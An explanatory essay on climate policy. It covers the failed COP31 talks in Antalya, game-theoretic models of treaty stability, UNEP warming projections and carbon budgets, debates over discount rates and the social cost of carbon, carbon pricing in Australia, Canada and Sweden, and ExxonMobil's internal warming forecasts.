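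### Antalya, November 2026

The thirty-first conference, COP31, opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026, while war between the United States and Iran kept energy prices high. Turkey held the presidency and Australia ran the negotiations. Besides the ordinary agenda, the two countries wanted an overall political statement, or "cover decision", which they named the Antalya Pact.

In the final draft, governments would have repeated the 1.5°C goal and aimed for electricity to supply 35% of consumers' energy use by 2035. They would also have aimed to expand carbon capture to at least a billion tonnes by the same year, according to Down To Earth. Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide from chimneys and burying or using it. Existing plants can trap only about 50 million tonnes a year. The draft did not mention coal, oil or gas.

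Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, rejected the draft on behalf of the European Union. The EU argued that governments were retreating from what they had accepted in Dubai, and that the draft's heavy emphasis on carbon capture could suggest that the technology was an alternative to cutting emissions. It also said that reaching consensus did not justify accepting a weak text. At least 32 countries rejected the draft, including the UK and some of the countries most vulnerable to climate change, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026).

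Mohammad Ayoub, a Saudi negotiator who spoke for the Arab Group, argued that countries should be free to choose any available technology and that carbon capture is a real solution. Asharq Al-Awsat's *السعودية تدافع عن تعدد الحلول المناخية وتتمسك بإبقاء الخيارات مفتوحة* reports that Ayoub said Arab states had caused less than 2% of historical emissions and other groups 55%. He also objected that the draft left out the money developing countries had asked for and any discussion of trade restrictions linked to climate policy. Mint's *COP31 talks collapse* reports that Russia's delegate argued that if oil and gas supply shrank faster than demand, prices would jump, people would switch to dirtier fuels and the poorest would suffer first.

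Both arguments are partly right. Rich countries caused most past emissions, which is a good reason for them to pay more. But carbon dioxide is usually counted in the country that burns the fuel, so the 2% excludes emissions from the oil that Arab states exported. Russia is right about the danger of cutting supply alone, but the Dubai wording covers energy systems as a whole, so countries could satisfy it by using less oil as well as by producing less.

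Sources disagree about who was to blame. *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal* (Volcovici and McFarlane, 2026) reports that negotiators from five regions mainly blamed the failure on Saudi resistance to language on fossil fuels. They also complained that Saudi officials had regular access to the presidency while small island states could not get a meeting. The presidency denied favouring anyone. Sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They report that EU officials said 130 countries supported a fossil fuel roadmap, although groups containing more than 100 developing countries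 did not.

The presidency had an interest in showing that it had come close. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister in charge of the negotiations, said more simply that some countries insisted on mentioning fossil fuels and others threatened to veto any text that did. The EU and its allies cast the final veto, but the draft they rejected omitted fossil fuels because of the earlier veto threat.

Countries divided differently over money. Developing countries had wanted a $120 billion target for adaptation (preparing for the effects of warming) and were angry that the presidency removed it. The Marshall Islands' envoy rejected the draft because it protected fossil fuels, but also complained that richer countries had brought no money.

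The conference closed on 22 November, two days late. Volcovici and McFarlane call it the first since 2009 to end without a political agreement. Countries did agree on 36 narrower items. They adopted guidance on international carbon markets, placed the Adaptation Fund fully under the Paris Agreement, and set rules for two more years of talks on climate finance. They will also design, in stages, a mechanism to help workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes the outcomes on these communities and on countries struck by disasters as fairly limited or procedural. Other items failed, including an extension of the convention's work programme on cutting emissions, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*.

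### Why treaties stay small or weak

Three years before Kyoto, the economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) gave a reason to expect trouble with such a treaty. No world government can make a country join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A simplified version of Barrett's game has 100 identical countries. Each decides whether to cut its emissions. Cutting costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *n* countries cut, then

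each country that cuts gets *n* − 3.5

each country that does not cut gets *n*

| Countries that cut | Each of them gets | Each other country gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 | 96.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 289.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 386 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 482.5 |
| 100 | 96.5 | – | 9,650 |

A country that cuts emissions alone loses 2.5, so none does. Four countries can form a treaty, because each then gains 0.5. None of them leaves, because the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop cutting too and the country that left would gain nothing. A fifth country would gain 1.5 by joining but gains 4 by staying out, because the other four cut anyway. For the same reason, any member of a five-country treaty would gain by leaving.

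The stable treaty has four members and achieves 4% of what full cooperation would. All 100 countries could sign a treaty and threaten to stop cutting if anyone left, but the threat is hard to believe. If one country left, the other 99 would still gain 95.5 each, and they would lose all of that by carrying out the threat.

A stable treaty can be large, but only when there is little to gain from it. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 95.5 instead of 3.5. By the same reasoning, the stable treaty has 96 members, but full cooperation would be worth only 4.5 to each country. Barrett therefore took a long list of signatures as weak evidence of success. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but it requires them to do almost nothing beyond what they chose for themselves.

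The game simplifies reality in some ways. Real countries differ in size, and the members of the G20, without the African Union, produce 76% of the world's emissions, so a treaty among a few giants could achieve much more than 4%. The cost of cutting emissions can also change. If it fell below 1, each country would cut without a treaty, which is why the price of solar power matters so much.

William Nordhaus, the economist whose estimates of Kyoto's costs appeared in the previous section, proposed changing the payoffs through trade. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), members adopt a common carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. In the game above, suppose that each member's tariffs cost each outsider 0.05. An outsider facing *n* members gets *n* − 0.05*n*. By joining, it would get *n* + 1 − 3.5 and pay no tariffs.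 Joining is better when

0.05*n* > 2.5, or *n* > 50

A club of 40 would therefore shrink back to four, while a club of 60 would grow to include everyone. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members worked similarly. Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 world regions. Without tariffs, the club broke up. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 a tonne, many stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

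Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is a strong assumption if they include the United States. The closest thing to a club tariff today is the EU's charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods. It is much narrower than his proposal, but many developing countries still complained about it at Antalya. Carbon Brief reports that around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge there to meet the 35% electricity target. They imposed no penalty on countries that did not sign.

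### Do governments wait for each other?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger doubt that free riding explains much of this. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they looked for evidence of it in archives, interviews with officials and data on national policies. They found little evidence that governments waited for others to act, or did more once a treaty dealt with free riding, as they would if they feared it. The EU and Japan ratified Kyoto after the United States had abandoned it, and many governments passed climate laws when no treaty required them to.

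Some researchers explain climate policy by conflict within each country between those who would lose from it, such as coal owners and their workers, and those who would gain. Australia, for example, introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after an election fought largely on the subject, although little had changed abroad. On this view, a government that refuses to act because China isn't acting may be repeating an argument that helps its own coal industry.

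Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023) that the theory of free riding does not predict what Aklin and Mildenberger were looking for, which was governments basing their own cuts on what others do. Their point holds in Barrett's game, where a country outside the treaty does best by not cutting, whether 10 or 90 others are cutting. A country may also cut emissions for its own reasons, such as cleaner air, and still cut far less than would be best for everyone. Evidence that governments act without waiting for others therefore does not count against free riding.

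Governments sometimes make their pledges conditional on what other countries do. Before Copenhagen, the EU offered to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, or by 30% if other rich countries made a comparable effort. They did not, and the EU's target stayed at 20%.

The two explanations are compatible. Domestic conflict helps determine how hard it is for a government to cut emissions, and so which countries act first. Because the benefits of cuts are shared across the world, even willing governments do less than the damage would justify. However, neither Barrett's game nor a purely domestic account describes what Saudi Arabia did at Antalya. A free rider would welcome other countries giving up oil, but Saudi Arabia sells oil, so their cuts are a direct loss to it. Tariffs on outsiders would not make up for that loss. Overcoming the exporters' opposition would require paying them or outvoting them.

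### Warming expected in 2015 and now

Every year, UNEP estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if countries keep their pledges, and how much if they only continue current policies. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| Year of the estimate | If countries keep their pledges | With current policies |
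|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3–3.5°C | – |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025) gives the 2015 figure and credits the Paris Agreement with lowering the projection by about 1°C. A year later the improvement was between 0.4 and 0.9°C. If countries also met their net-zero targets, most of which fall due around mid-century, warming would reach about 2.1°C.

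Small year-to-year changes in projected warming mean little. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, attributes 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025 to changes in method in its *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). A co-author quoted in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes the worse figure for 2026 to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. The withdrawal alone added about 0.1°C, according to Eos. Another UNEP report put warming under current policies at 2.6°C in September 2026, and the annual report put it at 2.8°C a month later.

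UNEP also measures the gap between what countries have pledged and what their goals would require. For warming to peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 45% below the 2025 level by 2035. Staying below 2°C would require a cut of 24%. The latest pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15%. Even if rich countries provide the help on which some pledges depend, the pledges fall 16 billion tonnes a year short of the 1.5°C path and 6 billion short of the 2°C path, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

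The shortfall for 1.5°C looks smaller than it used to because UNEP changed the benchmark. The 2025 report used a path with hardly any overshoot, on which countries had started cutting emissions in 2020. UNEP had to drop that path because its start date had passed. Measured against the old path, the shortfall would have been 25 billion tonnes.

There is a separate gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies would achieve, and a government can narrow it by abandoning its pledge. This gap also appears to have narrowed. Mail & Guardian explains that this is mostly because UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculation with American policies after the withdrawal.

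### Two figures for the carbon budget

UNEP's September report, *Limiting Overshoot*, is its first on the consequences of passing 1.5°C, according to *Statement* (2026) from the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington. According to the report, the world can emit no more than 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onwards if warming is to stay below 1.5°C. Anderson (2026) reports in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* that, to stay within that amount, the world would have had to start cutting emissions steadily in 2025 and reach zero by 2031. The figure of 150 billion tonnes in the first section comes from the Global Carbon Project's annual count, published in November.

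The difference almost certainly comes from the starting date and the choice of estimates. The budget did not grow in those two months. The project normally counts from the start of the following year, here 2027. Subtracting the 43 billion tonnes expected for 2026 lowers UNEP's figure to about 87 billion. In recent years the project has averaged a new estimate of this kind with the IPCC's older one, which allowed 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. The world has emitted about 290 billion since then, which leaves 210 billion. The average of 87 and 210 is a little under 150.

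The two estimates behind that average differ by more than 100 billion tonnes, so neither published figure is precise. A small error in measured warming to date, or in the effect of other gases, changes the remaining budget by several years of emissions. The difference between the published figures matters little for policy, because on either one the budget for 1.5°C would run out around 2029 or 2030 at the current rate of emissions.

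### How much the treaties achieved

UNEP claims that Paris lowered projected warming by a degree, but it compares the world before and after the agreement, and other things changed in between. Solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use grew more slowly than experts had predicted ten years earlier. The 2015 projection might therefore have been too high even without an agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. However, the slowdown began a little before Paris, when China's building boom eased.

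Economists could study Kyoto more closely because only some countries had targets. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, compared countries with targets to weighted averages of countries without them, and found little evidence that the protocol had reduced emissions. Maamoun (2019) used a similar method in *The Kyoto Protocol* and found emissions about 7% lower than they would have been without the protocol. Even that reduction applies only to the countries with targets, whose share of the world's emissions was shrinking.

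Some effects of the treaties are easier to see in particular decisions than in world totals. The EU set up its carbon market largely to meet its Kyoto target. At Paris, governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming. After it appeared in 2018, Britain's climate advisers recommended the net-zero target that Parliament adopted in 2019. Subsidies that governments introduced partly to meet climate targets also helped make solar power cheap. The treaties probably caused some of the fall in projected warming, but less than half of it. Nobody has a good way to measure their share, which would be higher if solar power would not have become cheap without climate targets.

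### Was anyone in control?

Governments had foreseen the harm by 1992, so the answer to the first question is yes. The second question is harder to answer. The conferences set goals for the whole world, and at Kyoto they also set targets for individual countries. Since Paris, each government has decided its own country's emissions cuts, and no body has the power to make those cuts add up to the global goals.

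The treaties meet the third test only weakly. Expected warming is lower than it was in 2015, and the treaties deserve part of the credit, but fossil emissions were still rising in 2025. The treaties fail the fourth test. Canada left Kyoto when staying would have cost it money. The United States refused to join Kyoto and has left the Paris Agreement twice. In Antalya, governments could not agree to repeat a phrase about fossil fuels that all of them had accepted three years earlier.

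## Carbon prices and the value placed on later harm

A government that doesn't want to wait for a treaty can set its own price on carbon dioxide emissions. Economists have long recommended a carbon price because it leaves it to everyone who burns fuel to find the cheapest way to burn less. If the price equals the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does, people cut emissions whenever cutting costs less than the damage. Most of the damage comes later, though, so whoever sets the price has to decide how much weight to give later losses.

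### The Ramsey rule

Over a century, a small difference in the discount rate has an enormous effect on what a loss counts for today. Most economists choose the rate by starting from a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

discount rate = pure time preference + elasticity × growth

Pure time preference is the yearly reduction in the weight given to people's well-being simply because it comes later. Growth is the yearly rise in what the average person consumes. The elasticity is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With an elasticity of 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and with an elasticity of 2, a quarter as much.

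Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of climate economics, chose much lower values than William Nordhaus, the American economist who later proposed climate clubs. The table also includes Weitzman's rough guess at the values most economists thought reasonable at the time, from *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007).

| | Pure time preference | Elasticity | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million lost in 100 years |
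|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Weitzman's guess | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2,900 |

Nordhaus's rate falls over time because his model assumes growth will slow. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives his long-term rate as 4.5%. At that rate, the same loss would be worth about $12,000 today.

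Weitzman used a simple calculation to show how much depends on these choices. Suppose the world could give up 1% of its income now to prevent a loss of 5% of its income a century later. The later loss grows with the economy, so

benefit for each dollar spent = 5 × *e* to the power of 100 × (growth − discount rate)

Each dollar spent brings a benefit of about $4.50 with Stern's values and 9 cents with Weitzman's guess, although the climate science is the same in both cases.

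### Whether later people should count for less

Stern set pure time preference near zero because he thought a person's date of birth should not affect how much their welfare counts. The remaining 0.1% a year allows for the chance of human extinction, which amounts to nearly 10% over a century. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, agree with him and note that Ramsey took the same view.

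Nordhaus preferred to start from the market rates of return at which people save and invest. He thought a government should not replace their preferences with those of a philosopher, and in a remark quoted by Drupp and colleagues, he compared this to "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". He also argued that investing could leave later generations better off. At 5.5%, $250,000 would grow to about $53 million in a century. A government that instead spent the $250,000 to prevent a $1 million loss a century later would leave those generations much poorer.

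That argument works only if somebody makes the investment and saves the proceeds for the people harmed by warming. No government is building such a fund for families on the coast of Bangladesh. Market rates are also a poor guide to what people owe each other, as Sterner and Persson argue, and it isn't clear which rate to use. The return on the safest government debt has been close to zero over long periods.

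Stern's values are awkward too, because people who cared that much about the future would save far more than anyone does. Weitzman counts this as a real problem for Stern.

The disagreement is more about how much a dollar is worth to richer future generations than about impatience. At 2% growth, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich, so with an elasticity of 2, an extra dollar will be worth about a fiftieth as much to them. This is a reasonable argument against asking the poor to sacrifice for the rich, but Sterner and Persson point out that economists seldom apply it except to future generations. With the same elasticity, a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for someone a hundred times poorer, which would justify huge transfers to poor countries now. And even with this growth, some of the people harmed by warming will still be poor.

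Sterner and Persson considered how the value of goods changes as some become scarcer than others. If factories produce more and more phones while clean water and wild species become scarcer, the water and species rise in value, and so does the damage from losing them. Sterner and Persson found that including this effect could justify emissions cuts as deep as those Stern recommended, even at a higher discount rate.

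Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 economists who had published on the subject what rate governments should use for projects lasting over a century. The answers ranged from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.3%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% accepted some rate between 1 and 3%. At 2%, the $1 million loss is worth $138,000 today, much closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's. The comparison is slightly unfair to Nordhaus, because the survey asked about a rate for risk-free benefits, while returns on ordinary investments include compensation for risk. Still, economists who study discounting agree more than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. They disagree most about pure time preference, for which the most common answer was zero and the mean was 1.1%.

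### Insurance against catastrophe

Weitzman doubted Stern's discount rate but thought Stern's conclusions might be right anyway. The IPCC's 2007 report projected about 2.8°C of further warming over the next century, averaged across its scenarios. Weitzman used its margins of error to estimate a roughly 3% chance of more than 6°C, which the planet has not experienced for tens of millions of years. Extra savings could pay for sea walls and air conditioners but could hardly compensate for such a disaster. He therefore compared cutting emissions to buying insurance, which people do even though their houses will probably not burn down.

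The argument depends on how quickly the probability of the worst outcomes falls. Suppose each extra degree of warming triples the damage. If each extra degree is also a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds three-tenths as much to the expected loss, and the total soon levels off. If each is half as likely, it adds one and a half times as much, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say a distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

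Economists have to estimate the average and spread of future growth from limited data. Weitzman showed that allowing for errors in those estimates produces fat tails, meaning that extremes are more likely than on the bell curve economists could use if they knew both figures. Under common assumptions about risk aversion, one more guaranteed unit of future consumption then has infinite expected value, because it would be so valuable in the worst cases. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) argues that this kind of uncertainty can easily matter more than the discount rate.

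Nordhaus replied that the result, which Weitzman called the Dismal Theorem, holds only with fat tails and strong risk aversion. It also seems too broad, because the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against asteroids. Weitzman himself did not take the infinity literally. The theorem gives a reason to spend more than an average forecast would justify, but it doesn't determine how much more. It also shows why uncertainty about how bad warming will be, a common excuse for delay, usually strengthens the case for acting.

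### The social cost of carbon in American rules

The social cost of carbon is the estimated present value of all the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with slightly more carbon dioxide, then discount the extra damage in each later year and add it up. A rule for power stations that cost $5 billion and prevented 100 million tonnes of emissions would cost $50 a tonne. It would pass a cost-benefit test if the social cost of carbon were $51 a tonne, but not if it were $5.

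American agencies began making these estimates after a 2008 court decision, and the government published the first figure shared across agencies in 2010, according to *Social Cost of Carbon*, an article on the environmental law blog Global ELR. Agencies have used the figure in more than 150 regulatory actions.

| Administration | Estimate per tonne | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | $42 | 3% |
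| Trump, first term | $1–7 | 3–7% |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | 3% |
| Biden, 2023 | $190 | 2% |
| Trump, second term | none | – |

The Obama figure comes from Friedman, a news reporter, and the others from Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024). The $42 and $51 estimates are the same figure in different years' dollars. The first Trump administration got its low figure by using higher discount rates and counting only damage within the United States. The 2023 increase came from both newer science and a lower discount rate. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raises the EPA model's estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 from $120 to $340, according to Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. The EPA acknowledged in a presentation (2024) that even the $190 estimate left out many kinds of damage.

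President Trump disbanded the group responsible for the estimates in January 2025. That May, the White House official Jeffrey Clark told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions wherever the law allowed. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) argued that the uncertainties were too great, including those about the right discount rate, future population and even whether human emissions were changing the climate. The estimates are uncertain, but leaving the damage out of a calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

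The EPA first left climate damage out of a major analysis in June 2025, when it proposed to repeal limits on carbon dioxide from power stations (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026 the administration revoked the 2009 "endangerment finding", the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. This finding had legally required the government to regulate the gases (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). Trump said the repeal, which also ended emissions standards for vehicles, would save $1.3 trillion. In the government's own analysis, the costs ranged from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs*).

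In September the EPA (2026) repealed most of the power station limits, projecting savings of $310 billion, and proposed to rescind the rest. The repeal took effect on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) report in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* that the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, has sued to overturn the repeal.

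Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing the rules for cars and power stations gives up more than $3.4 trillion of benefits, over five times what it saves. About $780 billion of that comes from ordinary air pollution, which would kill tens of thousands of Americans by 2050. For power stations alone, the lost health benefits are more than double the EPA's estimated savings. So if these figures are roughly right, the power station repeal loses more than it saves even when climate harm is left out.

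Some supporters of climate policy don't much regret the loss of the social cost of carbon. *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, argues that its end may be good for future policy. A workable alternative is to value carbon at the cost of meeting national emissions targets, as British officials have mostly done since 2009. This avoids estimating damage a century ahead, but choosing the targets still requires the same judgement about how much harm to later people should count.

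### Australia's carbon price, 2012 to 2014

The social cost of carbon affects which rules a government adopts, but emitters don't pay it as they would a carbon tax. Before Australia's election of August 2010, the Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised that there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. She lost her majority, and the Greens and independents whose votes she needed wanted a carbon price. The price began on 1 July 2012 at A$23 a tonne and applied to a few hundred large emitters, which passed most of the cost on to their customers. It was due to become a market in permits from 2015.

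The Treasury expected the carbon price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week. The government offered compensation averaging A$10.10 a week through tax cuts and higher pensions and family payments. It also more than tripled the income that people could earn before paying tax. Polls still found that most people expected the carbon price to leave them worse off. The compensation arrived in pay packets and pensions, where few people connected it with carbon, while the cost appeared on electricity bills, which had already risen steeply, mainly because companies had spent heavily on poles and wires.

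Tony Abbott, the leader of the opposition, promised to "axe the tax". His chief of staff, Peta Credlin, said years later that it had not really been a carbon tax, and that his team had deliberately made the argument about household budgets instead of the environment. Abbott's coalition won 90 of the 150 seats in September 2013, and Labor fell from 72 seats to 55. The carbon price was not the only reason for Labor's defeat, since the party had changed its leader twice in three years and voters were also angry about asylum policy. Parliament repealed the price in July 2014, but households kept most of the compensation.

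Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo, economists at the Australian National University, estimated in 2014 that the carbon price had cut emissions from electricity by 11 to 17 million tonnes, or a few per cent, over its two years. They thought the effect would have been larger if companies had expected the price to last.

### Canada's consumer charge, 2019 to 2025

Canada tried to avoid Australia's mistake by openly returning the revenue to households. From April 2019 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government put a charge on fuel in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. The charge started at C$20 a tonne of carbon dioxide and was due to reach C$170 by 2030. In 2024 it was C$80, which added about 18 cents to a litre of petrol. The government returned about 90% of the money, in equal amounts for families of the same size in the same province. In 2024 a family of four received C$1,120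 a year in Ontario and C$1,800 in Alberta. Rich people burn more fuel, so most households, and especially poorer ones, got back more than they paid in direct costs.

Many of them did not believe it. For *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the start of the charge. They found that people often didn't know they received a rebate or underestimated it. Political loyalty predicted people's beliefs better than their actual gains or losses did. The researchers then told some people the true amount of their own rebate. This did not increase support for the charge, and may have reduced it among Conservative voters.

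The government made things worse for itself. It first paid the rebate as a credit on tax returns, which is easy to miss, and the later quarterly deposits often appeared on bank statements under unclear names. A dispute over the wider costs added to the confusion. The parliamentary budget office estimated that most households would be worse off once slower economic growth was counted, then admitted in 2024 that it had mistakenly included the effects of a separate carbon price on industry. In October 2023 Trudeau exempted heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces, where his party was losing support. People elsewhere could reasonably ask why they still had to pay the charge on their heating.

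Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, revived the slogan "axe the tax". Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025, and his successor, Mark Carney, set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. British Columbia ended its own carbon tax, in place since 2008, on the same day. Four weeks later the Liberals won the election, after a campaign dominated by Donald Trump's threats against Canada. They had also won in 2019 and 2021 with the charge in force, so the results don't show that voters always punish a carbon tax. But Carney and his rivals for the party leadership had all concluded that the consumer charge was too politically risky to defend.

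Carney kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters. Most Canadians had never heard of this price, but analysts at the Canadian Climate Institute had expected it to cut far more emissions by 2030 than the consumer charge would.

### Why people cancel a price they once supported

Voters can sincerely support a future tax and then oppose it when it arrives. Suppose they count this year's gains and losses in full and everything later at half. A tax next year will cost each of them $100 and prevent $150 of damage the year after. Today the cost counts as $50 and the benefit as $75, so they approve. A year later they want the tax cancelled, even though they have learned nothing new, because the cost is now immediate and counts as $100 while the benefit still counts as $75. This is time inconsistency, the problem that Britain's Climate Change Act tries to solve. Discounting at a constant yearly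 rate does not cause it, because each year of delay then reduces costs and benefits by the same proportion, so the comparison gives the same result whenever people make it.

Companies also know that a new government may repeal a carbon price. A company might be able to spend $100 million on cleaner equipment that saves it $15 million a year in carbon charges. If the charge lasts ten years, the company saves $150 million and the equipment is worth buying. But if the charge has an even chance of being repealed after two years, the expected saving falls to $90 million, and the company keeps its old equipment. The carbon price then cuts emissions by less, so its opponents can say that it doesn't work. Abbott's promise to repeal the Australian price probably weakened it in this way from the day it began.

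Few people defend the benefits of a carbon price because they are spread so thinly. At the EPA's estimate of $190 a tonne, and if damage fell equally on everyone in the world, Canada's 41 million people would together avoid about $1 of damage for each tonne they did not emit. Other countries and later generations would get the rest. But Canadian drivers could see the price of petrol on a sign at every filling station. The rebate was supposed to give voters an immediate reason to support the charge, but it was paid as a deposit that went unnoticed, so it influenced them less than the price of petrol did.

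Similarly, a planned rise in French fuel taxes, including the carbon tax, set off the yellow vest protests in late 2018, and the government froze the carbon tax at €44.60 a tonne. It had put most of the revenue into its general budget, so rural drivers got almost nothing in return.

### Sweden's tax, since 1991

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 at about €25 a tonne and raised it over the following decades to more than €120, one of the highest in the world. Governments of the left and right kept it. The economist Julius Andersson estimated its effect on transport emissions in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (2019) by comparing the country with a "synthetic" Sweden, as Leroutier did for Britain's carbon price floor. From 1990 to 2005, the carbon tax and a new sales tax on fuel together cut Swedish transport emissions by about 11% in an average year, and the carbon tax alone cut them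 by about 6%. Drivers also responded about three times as strongly to a change in the carbon tax as to an equal change in the market price of fuel, perhaps because they expected the tax to last.

The tax began as part of a large reform that also cut income tax, so people who paid more for fuel kept more of their wages. Swedes had paid taxes on petrol since the 1920s and were used to them. They also had good alternatives for heating, because towns already had networks of hot-water pipes whose operators could switch from oil to wood waste, and nearly all of the country's electricity came from dams and reactors. To protect factories that competed abroad, the government charged them only a quarter of the full rate from 1993. It gradually raised them to the full rate by 2018, except for those in the European Union's carbon market. The lower rate meant smaller emissions cuts, but it kept the tax's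 most powerful potential opponents from fighting it while everyone else got used to paying.

Even in Sweden, high fuel prices have changed policy. Its governments have cut taxes on petrol and diesel since 2022. In 2024 ministers sharply reduced the amount of biofuel that suppliers had to mix into fuel, and transport emissions rose. The carbon tax remains in place after 35 years.

### Exxon's forecasts

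Impatience and inattention explain only part of the resistance. Some companies profit from each year of delay, and one of the largest had unusually good information about the harm. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined every global warming projection they could find in the documents of Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method used to judge them. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C a decade, very close to the actual rate. The company's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

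Exxon's public statements were different. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, disputed that the climate was warming and urged developing countries to avoid policies that restricted fossil fuels. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes found that about 80% of the company's internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the planet. Of its paid editorials in the *New York Times*, 12% accepted this and 81% expressed doubt.

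ExxonMobil answered that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and pointed to a 2019 New York judgment that cleared it of misleading investors and praised its staff. That case was about how the company had accounted for future carbon costs, and hardly touched on what it had told the public about science. A better defence is that Exxon's scientists published much of their work in journals and other researchers were making similar projections, so governments did not need the company's files to foresee the harm. The forecasts are strong evidence of what the company's managers could have known when they encouraged doubt, but weaker evidence that honesty from Exxon would have changed climate policy.

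Courts may still decide what oil companies owe. Boulder County in Colorado has sued Suncor and ExxonMobil for the local costs of climate change, and the Supreme Court scheduled arguments in the case for 5 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026), the case and the EPA's attempt to give up its authority over power stations could affect each other. Oil companies have long argued that federal regulation rules out such lawsuits. That argument is harder to make if the federal government says it has no power to regulate.

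### Lobbying, subsidies and satisfied customers

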